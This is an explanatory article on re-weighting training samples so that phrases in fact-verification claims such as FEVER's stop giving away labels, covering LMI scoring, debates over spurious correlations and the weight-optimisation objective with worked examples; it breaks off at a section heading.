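# Re-weighting training samples to remove spurious correlations between phrases and labels

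## How phrases come to give away the label

Phrase re-weighting is a way of training a text classifier on data in which some phrases occur mostly with one label. Before training, it weights the samples so that each phrase is spread as evenly as possible over the labels in the weighted data. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed the method in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* for systems that check factual claims, and later researchers applied it to hate speech detection.

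A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, its labels or classes. In supervised training, developers supply many samples, each one a text x⁽ⁱ⁾ with its correct label y⁽ⁱ⁾, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the classifier's parameters to make the training loss small. The loss is a sum over the n samples:

Σᵢ L(x⁽ⁱ⁾, y⁽ⁱ⁾), for i = 1, …, n

L is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability and close to zero when it gives that label a high one. The sum counts every sample equally and depends only on these probabilities, not on how the classifier arrived at them. If nine out of ten samples containing "did not" have the same label, parameters that respond to "did not" lower the loss, even if the phrase is irrelevant to the task.

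The unit of analysis throughout is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. For example, "did not" is a bigram, an n-gram of two words. A give-away phrase is an n-gram that occurs mostly with one label, so that a model can guess the label from it without doing the task.

### The FEVER data

Schuster and colleagues worked on FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 short claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) introduced. A system receives a claim, looks for evidence in the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages, and chooses one of three labels: SUPPORTS if the evidence supports the claim, REFUTES if it contradicts the claim, and NOT ENOUGH INFO if it is not enough to decide.

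The label is supposed to depend on the claim and the evidence together. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until she won the tournament in July 2019. A system that checks the claim against the current Wikipedia page can label it correctly both before and after her win. A system that has learned to label claims containing "failed to" as false would have been wrong before her win and right afterwards only by luck.

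The training set has 80,035 SUPPORTS claims, 29,775 REFUTES claims and 35,639 NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, or roughly 55%, 20% and 25%. The development set, on which Schuster and colleagues measured accuracy, is balanced, with 6,666 claims for each label, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 33.3% on it. This is the majority baseline.

### Classifiers that see only the claim

An easy way to check whether a dataset of this kind tests what it should is to train a classifier on the claims alone. If the labels depended on the evidence, this claim-only classifier should do little better than the baseline. Schuster and colleagues ran the check with BERT, a language model that Google had pre-trained on large amounts of text, including Wikipedia. The claim-only BERT reached 61.7%. NSMN, the leading system in the FEVER shared task, had access to the evidence and reached 69.7%, only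 eight points more.

One of the original FEVER systems, which also used evidence, scored 52.1%, lower than a model that had never seen any. The comparison is a little unfair because the FEVER system had to find its own evidence and often found the wrong sentences. When Thorne and colleagues gave it the correct evidence, it reached 80.8%, so the right evidence helps a good deal. But imperfect retrieval cannot explain why a classifier without any evidence scores 28 points above the baseline.

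Researchers had already found the same fault in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported 67% accuracy on the SNLI dataset from the hypothesis alone, against a baseline of 34%, and found that words such as "nobody" and "never" marked contradictions. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested ten such datasets and beat the majority baseline on six, again using only the hypothesis.

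A high claim-only score has two possible causes, which call for different remedies. The classifier may have learned give-away phrases, or it may have learned the relevant facts during pre-training. For example, a model pre-trained on Wikipedia could judge "Trevor Griffiths was born on April 4, 1935" without evidence because the playwright's birth date was in its training data. Re-weighting phrases would not change that.

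To separate the two, Schuster and colleagues replaced BERT with InferSent, an older sentence classifier whose only outside knowledge comes from its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. They trained it twice on the claims alone. It scored 57.3% with GloVe embeddings, which encode how words co-occur in a large body of text, and 54.1% with random embeddings, which encode nothing. GloVe's prior knowledge therefore accounted for 3.2 points of the 24-point margin over the baseline. The classifier must have learned something from the FEVER claims themselves to gain the other 21 points. It is unlikely to have memorised facts, because Thorne and colleagues had put all the claims from any one Wikipedia page in the same set. A model that learned about one actor in training would mostly be tested on other actors. Schuster and colleagues conjectured that world knowledge is not the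 main reason for the claim-only result.

The experiment bounds the effect only for InferSent. It doesn't show how much of BERT's further 4.4 points comes from knowing facts about the world and how much from reading claims better. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters only the claims from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER, and asked for one of two labels. The models had no training on the task, so they had little chance to learn its phrase-label correlations, yet they scored 61–64% where chance is 50%. With the evidence they scored 76–82%. A claim-only score above chance is therefore weaker proof of give-away phrases today than it was in 2019, and anyone who repeats the check on a current model needs a control like the InferSent one.

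### How annotation creates the phrases

The phrases entered FEVER through the way people wrote the claims. Thorne and colleagues' annotators started from a sentence in a Wikipedia introduction and wrote claims that followed from it. They then altered each claim in up to six ways, by rephrasing it, negating it, substituting something similar or something dissimilar, and making it more specific or more general. In the guidelines' examples, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes "Obama has never been to the UK before" when negated and "Barrack Obama visited a country in the EU" when made more general. In a separate stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence looked for evidence and assigned the label.

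Negated claims usually end up with the label REFUTES because of how they are produced. The starting claim is true, because it comes from Wikipedia, so its negation is false, and the annotator in the second stage finds a sentence that refutes it. To get a negated claim with the label SUPPORTS, somebody would have to negate a false claim or start from a Wikipedia sentence that already says what did not happen, and encyclopedia introductions seldom contain such sentences. The individual labels are correct, as with "Quinoa did not originate in South America", which is a valid REFUTES claim. The problem is the high proportion of negated claims that have this label. Gururangan and colleagues make the same point about inference data, where the artifacts make no single example incorrect but the distribution of the samples is flawed.

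Thorne and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to highlight any alteration containing "not" and discourage its use. This had limited success. In *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020) drew samples with equal numbers of each label and found that 86% of the claims containing "not" were REFUTES. Annotators could also negate a sentence in other ways, and "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to" are all among the strongest REFUTES phrases in the data. Discouraging "not" may have led some annotators to use these phrases instead.

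Changes that keep a claim true also introduce phrases that hint at the label. Making a true claim more general keeps it true, and a natural way to generalise is to use "at least one", as in "There has been at least one windstorm in Stanley Park". According to conference slides by Schuster and colleagues, 90% of the claims with "at least one" in the training data are labelled SUPPORTS.

Claims that people write without altering facts give away the label less, as expected if altering facts causes the problem. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) had workers turn yes-or-no questions from a search engine into statements while keeping as many of the original words as possible. A BERT model given only the claims scored 62.2% on the three labels of the resulting data, against a majority baseline of 60.5%. That margin is under two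 points, compared with 28 on FEVER.

Evidence can also contain shortcuts to the label. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) showed in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that a model that had learned the NOT ENOUGH INFO label from samples with a placeholder in the evidence field recognised none of the harder cases, in which the evidence is on topic but incomplete. Phrase re-weighting, as Schuster and colleagues defined it, uses only the words of the claim, so it does not correct for shortcuts in the evidence.

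### Scoring the phrases

To find the give-away phrases one needs a score for how strongly a phrase w goes with a label l. The obvious candidate is the share of the phrase's occurrences that fall under the label:

p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

A p(l|w) of 0.83 for "did not" and REFUTES means that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in REFUTES claims. This measure is fine for describing one phrase but fails for ranking all phrases, because most phrases in any text collection are rare, and a phrase that occurs once has p(l|w) = 1 for the label it occurs with. Schulte and colleagues counted 14,320 single words and bigrams in the FEVER training claims and found that 12,126 of them, about 85%, occur with only one label. None of these occurs in more than 1% of the claims. A ranking by p(l|w) would therefore start with a tie among thousands of phrases that occur with only one label by chance.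 Poliak and colleagues had the same problem with inference data and excluded every word with fewer than five occurrences.

Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI) instead, a score from the study of word co-occurrence:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is count(w, l) / |D| and p(l) is count(l) / |D|, where |D| is the number of occurrences of all n-grams in the dataset. The logarithm compares how often the label occurs with the phrase to how often it occurs overall. It is zero when the phrase makes no difference, and negative when the phrase makes the label less likely. The factor in front measures how often the phrase and label occur together.

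Suppose a dataset has a million bigram occurrences and a fifth of them are in REFUTES claims, so that p(l) = 0.2. Four invented phrases then score as follows, with natural logarithms and LMI in millionths:

| Phrase | Occurrences | In REFUTES claims | Share in REFUTES | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common and one-sided | 1,000 | 830 | 0.83 | 1,181 |
| B, rare and wholly one-sided | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 3 |
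| C, common and half-and-half | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 458 |
| D, very common and neutral | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0 |

Phrase B ranks first by p(l|w), but phrase A's LMI is more than 350 times higher. The logarithm can't exceed log(1/0.2), about 1.6, even for a phrase that appears only in REFUTES claims, and phrase A already gets 1.4. The frequency factor, in contrast, can differ between phrases by a factor of thousands. Phrase B would need some 734 occurrences, all in REFUTES claims, to match phrase A's LMI. This emphasis on frequency suits the purpose, since a phrase with two occurrences can hardly affect the training loss and a phrase with a thousand can.

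The price is that a frequent phrase can score well on a mild preference, as phrase C does. In the search-question data Thorne and colleagues found high LMI for bigrams such as "the same" and "is the", which are common but give nothing away. It is sensible to read LMI and p(l|w) side by side, as in these four of the ten bigrams that Schuster and colleagues rank highest for REFUTES:

| Bigram | LMI, training (millionths) | Share in REFUTES, training | Share in REFUTES, development |
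|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| to be | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| unable to | 369 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

"To be" ranks above "unable to" because it occurs more often. Of the training claims that contain "to be", 50% are REFUTES, which is two and a half times what chance would give, since 20% of all training claims are REFUTES.

All four shares are higher in the development set, but for "did not" the difference in class balance accounts for the whole rise. In training, claims containing "did not" are 11% SUPPORTS, 83% REFUTES and 6% NOT ENOUGH INFO. Dividing each figure by its label's share of the training set, to mimic a balanced sample, and rescaling gives about 4%, 90% and 5%, close to the development set's 5%, 90% and 5%. The correlation is essentially the same in both sets, so relying on "did not" also helps a model at test time, and ordinary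 development accuracy cannot reveal that reliance. Schuster and colleagues therefore also built the Symmetric test set, in which claim phrases do not help predict the label.

Phrases give away the other two labels less strongly. The top SUPPORTS bigrams include "least one" and "person who", both at 0.90 in training but 0.77 and 0.61 in development. For NOT ENOUGH INFO, the top bigram, "worked with", reaches only 0.40, and three of the top ten are names (Wyatt Earp, Will Ferrell, Tim Rice) that never occur in the development claims.

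Researchers disagree about how much of the dataset this affects. Schulte and colleagues point out that "not", though it appears mostly with one label, occurs in only 4% of claims, and they judge FEVER "somewhat free of superficial artefacts". Schuster and colleagues considered the thousand highest-ranking bigrams for each label together and found that these could give away the label of 34.3% of the REFUTES claims in the development set, 32.8% of the SUPPORTS claims and 16.2% of the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. The second method is closer to the behaviour of a classifier, which can draw on hundreds of weak cues at once, and it fits better with the 54.1% that InferSent reached from random embeddings. Neither count shows how much of that 54.1% is due to phrases rather than to other features of a claim, such as its length, which Gururangan and colleagues found to be informative in inference data.

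## When a correlation between a phrase and a label is spurious

Phrase re-weighting tries to spread every n-gram in the claims evenly over the labels, including any that occur mostly with one label for a good reason. Whether this is a fault depends on what makes a correlation spurious, and researchers use the word in several senses. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 publications and found that only 4% relied on causality. In 44% of them, a correlation was considered spurious because it fails on new data, in 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% because it does harm, and in 18% because a human would not use it. Some publications gave more than one of these reasons.

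These grounds can conflict. The phrase "did not" predicts the label REFUTES as well in FEVER's development set as in its training set, so the correlation holds on new data of the same kind. But a human checker with the evidence at hand would not use the phrase to decide the label. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness more often reflects what the developer wants the model to do, and is rarely a property of the data.

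### The strict view

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a rule that doesn't require judging words individually. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input gives any information about the label. In most of their analysis, a feature is the presence of a word, so p(y|xᵢ) must be 0.5 for every word xᵢ when there are two labels, and 1/3 when there are three. They argue that all complex language-understanding tasks are competency problems, and that every correlation between a single word and a label in these tasks is therefore spurious.

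Gardner and colleagues start from two premises. The first is that the meaning of a text comes from the way its words combine, and negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse the contribution of any one word. A competent speaker would therefore not judge a film review by the word "amazing" alone. The second is that the dataset exists to teach or measure the understanding of language. They concede that somebody who only wants accurate sentiment labels is right to use the correlation between "amazing" and praise.

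The premise about language is not enough to imply an even spread. If context can reverse a word's meaning, the word doesn't determine the label, but it may still make one label more likely. For "amazing" to be uninformative, context would have to reverse it in about half its uses, yet a competent speaker would bet that a review containing "amazing" is positive. The even spread therefore depends on the premise about purpose, which anyone who trains a classifier for practical use can reject.

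Gardner and colleagues also make an exception to their rule, which was meant to make judgements about individual cases unnecessary. In a grammar dataset about whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it, the pair "have" and "of" occurs almost entirely with one label. They do not count this pair as an artifact, because English grammar nearly determines the answer.

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) apply the rule only to natural language inference and duplicate-question detection, where they consider it "relatively uncontroversial". In both tasks, as in fact verification, the label describes a relation between two texts, so a word in one text should do little to determine the label.

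### A model of annotator bias and a test for it

To explain why real datasets break the rule, Gardner and colleagues imagine an annotator who draws samples from an unbiased source. If a sample contains the word xᵢ and has label 0, the annotator discards it with probability rᵢ and draws again. Half of the samples with the word have label 1, and the annotator keeps them all. The other half have label 0, and the annotator keeps a share 1 − rᵢ of them. The share of label 1 among the samples with the word is then

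p(y=1 | xᵢ) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − rᵢ)) = 1 / (2 − rᵢ)

This gives 0.5 for an unbiased annotator, 0.67 for rᵢ = 0.5 and 0.91 for rᵢ = 0.9. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so more data from the same annotators does not change the bias. It only reduces random variation, which makes smaller biases detectable.

Gardner and colleagues offer this model as an approximation of the outcome, not as a description of how annotators think. But it assumes the disputed point, that words in the source carry no information about the label. Under that assumption, any uneven spread of labels must come from the annotator.

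The test for such a departure is a z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share of the label among the n occurrences of the word, and p₀ is the share it would have if all labels were equally common. In the SNLI inference data, Serrano and colleagues found "nobody" in 2,368 training samples labeled "contradiction" and in 13 with other labels. With p₀ = 1/3, z is about 68. Gardner and colleagues used a 1% significance level, corrected for testing 28,000 words, which puts the threshold for z at about 5. A word with 100 occurrences crosses this threshold when 57% of them have the same label, and a word with 10,000 occurrences crosses it at 36%.

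Like LMI, the z-statistic favours frequent words, and "for" and "to" have the highest values for SNLI's neutral label. A high z shows that an imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance, but the imbalance may be small. To test whether such words affect a model's predictions, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a relative of BERT, after it was trained on SNLI. On average, the probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the results may not reflect how a model uses the words in context.

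The even share is also a questionable baseline when the labels are unbalanced. In FEVER's training data, a phrase unrelated to the label would have about 55% of its claims labeled SUPPORTS, because 55% of all claims are, and the test would flag the phrase if it were frequent enough. Eisenstein (2022) notes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the strict view works equally well if it requires only that word and label be independent. The target for each phrase would then be the overall label distribution.

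### Whether changing the word changes the label

Eisenstein's main objection is that the strict view treats very different correlations alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews because the reviewers like pizza. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word never changes the label. Eisenstein recommends removing correlations between a word and a label that is invariant to it. These correlations are likely to fail in other data, because we can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

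He supports this with a toy grammar in which a review consists of a topic, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective phrase. Only the verb and the adjective phrase determine the sentiment. For each of the three parts to be uninformative on its own, each topic must get as many positive as negative reviews, and half the reviews of each sentiment must use negation. Half of all praise would then look like "the pizza wasn't disappointing", and half of all complaints like "the pizza wasn't great". People do not write like this, so labels are spread unevenly across phrases even when the annotation is not at fault.

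In the toy grammar, changing the adjective reverses the sentiment even when every part is uninformative on its own. This is also a point in favour of re-weighting, because balancing a phrase across labels doesn't make it irrelevant. A model can still use the phrase together with its context.

Applying Eisenstein's criterion requires knowing what causes the label, which a dataset alone does not show. People can often judge this for individual words. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) call a word's correlation with a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label. In film reviews, the correlation is genuine for "wonderful" and spurious for "Spielberg". Their two annotators agreed on 96% of the words, and most disagreements came from differing knowledge of slang and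 abbreviations.

Negation is a bigger difficulty. The correlation between negation words and labels in inference data was among the discoveries that started this research, but changing "not" can change the label. As Eisenstein admits, neither an even spread nor invariance gives a reason to treat "not" differently from an adjective such as "delicious".

### Necessary but not sufficient

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) deals with negation by defining two probabilities. The probability of necessity is how likely the label is to change if another fitting word replaces the original word in a sample that has both the word and the label. The probability of sufficiency is how likely the label is to appear if the word is added to a sample that has neither.

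In film reviews, "Spielberg" scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" can be necessary for a label without being sufficient. For example, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" have the label "contradiction". With "not" blanked out, nobody could tell what the label should be, but "not" produces no contradiction with most other premises. A model therefore has to use "not", and goes wrong only when it uses the word without the rest of the input.

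The distinction also predicts where balancing falls short. Joshi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large on the MNLI inference data, training the model on one group of samples with evenly spread labels and testing it on another. When the groups differed only in whether the hypothesis ended in "!!", an irrelevant feature the researchers had added, accuracy varied little. When the groups differed in how many words the premise and hypothesis shared, a model trained on high-overlap samples did poorly on low-overlap ones, although overlap did not predict the label in training. Low-overlap samples often require other knowledge, such as that somebody in northern Canada lives in a cold place. When labels are evenly spread, relying on a necessary feature alone no longer helps the model in training, but the model still needs examples of how that feature combines with others.

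Joshi and colleagues measure spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, but concede that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of nearly any word. In practice they would treat a word with a high probability of sufficiency as legitimate, but they set no threshold. Measuring the probability of sufficiency or necessity also requires people to label the altered samples.

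In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) avoid that labour by estimating necessity and sufficiency from the model's outputs. They switch off the model's internal features one at a time and retrain the last layer, with sample weights, to favour features that score well on both. But a model that depends on a give-away phrase will also change its output when that phrase's feature is switched off, so these estimates cannot establish that a feature is legitimate.

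### The case against full balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that context can reverse the meaning of any word, and point out that it can do the same to any pair of words. Their toy training set has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set satisfies the strict view. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs, then triples, and so on up to the length of the longest text, at which point nothing in the input would predict the label. Serrano and colleagues observed the first step of this problem in real data. When they weighted samples to balance single words, the correlations between bigrams and labels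 became stronger.

The regress destroys the signal only if the balancing covers the whole input. Schuster and colleagues balance only the claim. Even if every claim were paired with evidence for it and evidence against it, as in their Symmetric test set, the claim and evidence together would still determine the label. A film review has no second text, so the regress would cover the whole input and destroy the signal.

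Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. Writers leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A model could not learn these defaults from a fully balanced dataset. This matters only if the model should use defaults when the context gives too little information, and if it has to learn them from the task's training data. In fact verification, the model should not fall back on defaults, because it should follow the evidence when that contradicts what is usually true. A pre-trained model may also have learned the defaults already.

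Schwartz and Stanovsky's own example shows that defaults can mislead in sentiment analysis too. A RoBERTa model rated "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, though the sentence doesn't say whether the speaker liked the movie. They would often prefer a model to abstain in such cases. They grant that partial balancing can improve generalisation, and their objection doesn't extend to social biases, where the aim is to keep the model from learning the default.

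### Whether the model uses the correlation

These arguments concern the data and the task, but a model may also ignore a correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to rewrite samples, removing a suspect pattern while preserving the correct label, and measured how much a classifier's prediction changed. By this test, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns that correlated with labels in MNLI, and RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ranking phrases by correlation therefore only identifies candidates, and re-weighting may target some phrases that the model would have ignored anyway.

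### Three cases

Schuster and colleagues wrote the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" for their Symmetric test set. The claim is labeled SUPPORTS when paired with invented evidence that he never went there, and REFUTES when paired with the real evidence that he spent about twenty years at Plato's Academy in Athens. Deleting "did not" would reverse either label, but the phrase doesn't determine the label without the evidence. It correlates with REFUTES because of how annotators wrote the claims. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced inference data but not in text produced under more natural conditions.

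Spreading each phrase evenly across the labels is a sound target here because it removes the shortcut and keeps the relation between claim and evidence intact. With three labels, the one-third share is a convention, because the task doesn't determine how often evidence should be missing. Matching each phrase's label distribution to the overall one would serve the same purpose.

The word "terrible" is correlated with negative film reviews because of what it means, and adding it to a favourable review will often make the review less favourable. Under the strict view, this correlation is still spurious, since a reviewer may write "not terrible" or praise an actor's terrible villain. Ravuru and Srivastava found that 75–84% of the IMDB film reviews matching word lists that included "terrible" were negative. If 80% of reviews with the word were negative, each positive one would need four times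 the weight of a negative one to balance the labels. The model would then wrongly learn that "terrible" on its own is no evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

Correcting for such words also gains little. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed them, BERT's predictions moved by less than one point on average, and correcting for the word lists left accuracy at about 92%. The edited reviews still expressed the same opinion, so BERT may well have used the words when they were present, but it didn't depend on them. Independence from the label is the right training target for "Spielberg" in these reviews but the wrong one for "terrible", though spreading "terrible" evenly across labels can be useful in a test of whether a model understands negation.

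A slur in a tweet can be abuse from an outsider or ordinary speech within the group it names, depending on who is speaking to whom, which the tweet often doesn't reveal. If a classifier has only the text, its best estimate of the probability of abuse is the actual frequency of abuse among tweets with the slur, and there is no reason to expect that to be one half. The training labels may overstate this frequency if annotators mistook in-group speech for abuse. Re-weighting would then move the estimate in the right direction, but because it treats every label as correct, it would give no extra weight to in-group tweets wrongly labeled as abusive.

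Correcting too strongly can also harm the people the classifier is supposed to protect. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two corrections for a classifier of toxic comments, one based on insults alone and one based largely on terms for religious, ethnic and other groups. The correction for group terms gave higher accuracy on non-toxic comments mentioning any of eight groups, but lower accuracy on toxic ones. That trade-off may be acceptable for a neutral term such as "Muslim", because mentioning a group is not abuse and the term should not count towards the label. But a slur is often the abuse itself, so spreading it evenly across toxic and non-toxic labels is too crude a target. A better target would require correct labels and some information about the speaker.

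## How the sample weights are computed

In fact verification, a reasonable target is for each phrase in the claims to occur equally often with every label. Schuster and colleagues turn this target into an optimisation problem whose unknowns are additional weights α⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ 0, one for each training sample. Sample i then counts 1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾ times in the training loss instead of once.

### The weighted share and the objective

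In unweighted data, the share of a phrase's claims that have label c is a ratio of two counts. Schuster and colleagues keep the ratio but count each claim with its weight:

bⱼᶜ = Σᵢ I[wⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾] · (1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾) · I[y⁽ⁱ⁾ = c] / Σᵢ I[wⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾] · (1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here I[wⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾] is 1 if the claim in sample i contains phrase wⱼ and 0 otherwise, and I[y⁽ⁱ⁾ = c] is 1 if sample i has label c and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the total weight of all claims that contain the phrase, and the numerator is the total weight of those that also have label c. Schuster and colleagues call bⱼᶜ the bias of the phrase towards the label.

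They then look for the weights that minimise

Σⱼ max_c(bⱼᶜ) + λ‖α‖₂, for j = 1, …, |V|

where V is the vocabulary of n-grams in the claims. Each phrase contributes only its largest share. A phrase's shares add up to 1, so with k labels the largest cannot be smaller than 1/k, and it equals 1/k only if all the shares are equal. Lowering the largest share therefore moves the phrase towards an even spread. With FEVER's three labels, the lowest possible value is 1/3.

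The maximum doesn't depend on how the rest is divided among the other labels, so a phrase spread 40/40/20 contributes 0.4, the same as one spread 40/30/30. Serrano and colleagues sought the same even spread for single words, but minimised the squared distance of each share from 1/k instead. By that measure, the 40/40/20 phrase is four times as uneven as the 40/30/30 one.

The second term penalizes large weights. The norm ‖α‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all squared α⁽ⁱ⁾, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, many sets of weights would give the same shares, including sets that put very large weights on a few claims.

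Neither formula refers to the classifier. Schuster and colleagues can therefore compute the weights once, before training, and use them with any model. They did so with BERT and with ESIM, an older neural network for comparing two texts. The training loss becomes

Σᵢ (1 + α⁽ⁱ⁾) · L(x⁽ⁱ⁾, y⁽ⁱ⁾)

Choosing α during training to minimise this loss would defeat the purpose of re-weighting, because the optimiser would set every α⁽ⁱ⁾ to zero. Any positive α⁽ⁱ⁾ adds to the loss, and it adds most for samples that the model gets wrong.

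### A worked example with one phrase

Suppose that ten claims contain "did not", eight labelled REFUTES and two labelled SUPPORTS, and leave aside all other phrases and the third label. The largest share is 8/10 = 0.8. If each of the two SUPPORTS claims gets the same additional weight α, the share of REFUTES becomes

b = 8 / (8 + 2(1 + α)) = 4 / (5 + α)

With α = 3, each SUPPORTS claim counts four times, and b falls to 8/16 = 0.5. A larger α would give SUPPORTS the larger share, and the maximum would rise again.

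Whether the optimiser goes that far depends on λ. Two equal weights α have the norm √2·α, so the objective is

4 / (5 + α) + λ√2·α, for α between 0 and 3

At α = 0, the first term falls by 0.16 per unit of α and the second rises by 1.41λ. If λ is above about 0.113, the second term rises faster than the first falls, so α stays at zero. At α = 3, the first term is still falling by 0.0625 per unit, so for λ below about 0.044 the optimum is to flatten the phrase completely. For λ between these values, the optimal α is between 0 and 3. For example, λ = 0.07 gives α ≈ 1.36 and b ≈ 0.63.

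Giving one SUPPORTS claim an additional weight of 6 and the other none would also bring b to 0.5. But the norm of these weights is 6, compared with 4.24 for two weights of 3, so the penalty is smaller when the weight is shared among the available claims.

These thresholds depend on the paper's use of an unsquared norm. Many regularisation methods square the norm, which would make its slope zero at α = 0. Some re-weighting would then always improve the objective, however large λ is, and complete flattening would require λ below about 0.005. At λ = 0.03, the unsquared norm gives a share of 0.5 and the squared norm gives about 0.67.

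With the unsquared norm, the right λ also depends on the size of the dataset. If the dataset held 10,000 copies of the example, each with its own phrase and its own ten claims, the sum of the shares would be 10,000 times as large, but the norm would be only 100 times as large, because it is a square root. Both thresholds would therefore rise a hundredfold, to about 4.4 and 11.3. The same λ may produce much more or much less flattening on a dataset of a different size.

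Because α may only add weight, flattening requires an α with a larger norm. If negative values were allowed, the smallest α that reaches 0.5 would add 0.6 to each SUPPORTS claim and subtract 0.6 from each REFUTES claim, with a norm of 1.90 instead of 4.24. But each REFUTES claim would then have a weight of only 0.4. Under the rule, every claim keeps at least its original weight in the loss, and the method doesn't discard any data. Each REFUTES claim still loses relative influence, falling from a tenth of the total weight to a sixteenth. Serrano and colleagues let the optimiser lower weights as well as raise them. Their weights must be positive and average 1, so some samples end up below 1, and their objective doesn't penalise large weights.

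### Phrases that share a claim

A real claim contains many phrases, and its weight affects all of them at once. Let b be a phrase's largest share, let W be the total weight of the claims that contain it, and call the label with that share its leading label. A small increase in the weight of one of these claims changes b at the rate

−b / W, if the claim has a different label from the leading one
(1 − b) / W, if the claim has the leading label

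The sum of these rates over all phrases in the claim determines whether additional weight lowers the first part of the objective.

To see the conflict, let one of the two SUPPORTS claims with "did not" also contain "at least". Suppose "at least" occurs in four SUPPORTS claims, including this one, and in one REFUTES claim without "did not". Its largest share is also 0.8, but towards SUPPORTS. An additional weight of 3 on the shared claim helps to flatten "did not" and raises the share for "at least" to 7/8 = 0.875. These are some of the possible choices:

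| α, shared claim | α, other SUPPORTS claim with "did not" | α, REFUTES claim with "at least" | Largest share, "did not" | Largest share, "at least" | Norm of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 4.24 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.48 |

Moving all the additional weight for "did not" to the other SUPPORTS claim does not change the label balance of "at least", but it gives the weights a higher norm. Of the two choices in the middle rows, this one is better only if λ is below about 0.043. The last row balances the labels for both phrases with the smallest norm. This is possible because each phrase appears in a claim that does not contain the other, so the optimiser can add weight for each phrase separately.

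The rates at α = 0 already point in this direction. They are −0.04 for the shared claim, −0.08 for the other SUPPORTS claim and −0.16 for the REFUTES claim. The shared claim's rate is closest to zero because its two phrases have opposite effects.

With thousands of overlapping phrases, a perfect solution is unlikely to exist. Serrano and colleagues warn that improving the balance for some words can worsen it for others, and their own results show how far an optimiser gets. They measured the average gap between a word's label shares and the overall label shares in the weighted data:

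| Dataset | Words | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| QNLI (inference) | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 |
| MNLI (inference) | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 |

The weights removed less than a third of the average gap on SNLI and made it almost four times as large on MNLI. Serrano and colleagues point out that MNLI had little imbalance to remove, but this doesn't explain why the gap grew, since the optimiser could have left it unchanged by weighting all samples equally. Either the optimiser failed to find a good solution, or reducing the squared error it minimised doesn't reliably reduce the average gap.

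### Limits that follow from the formulas

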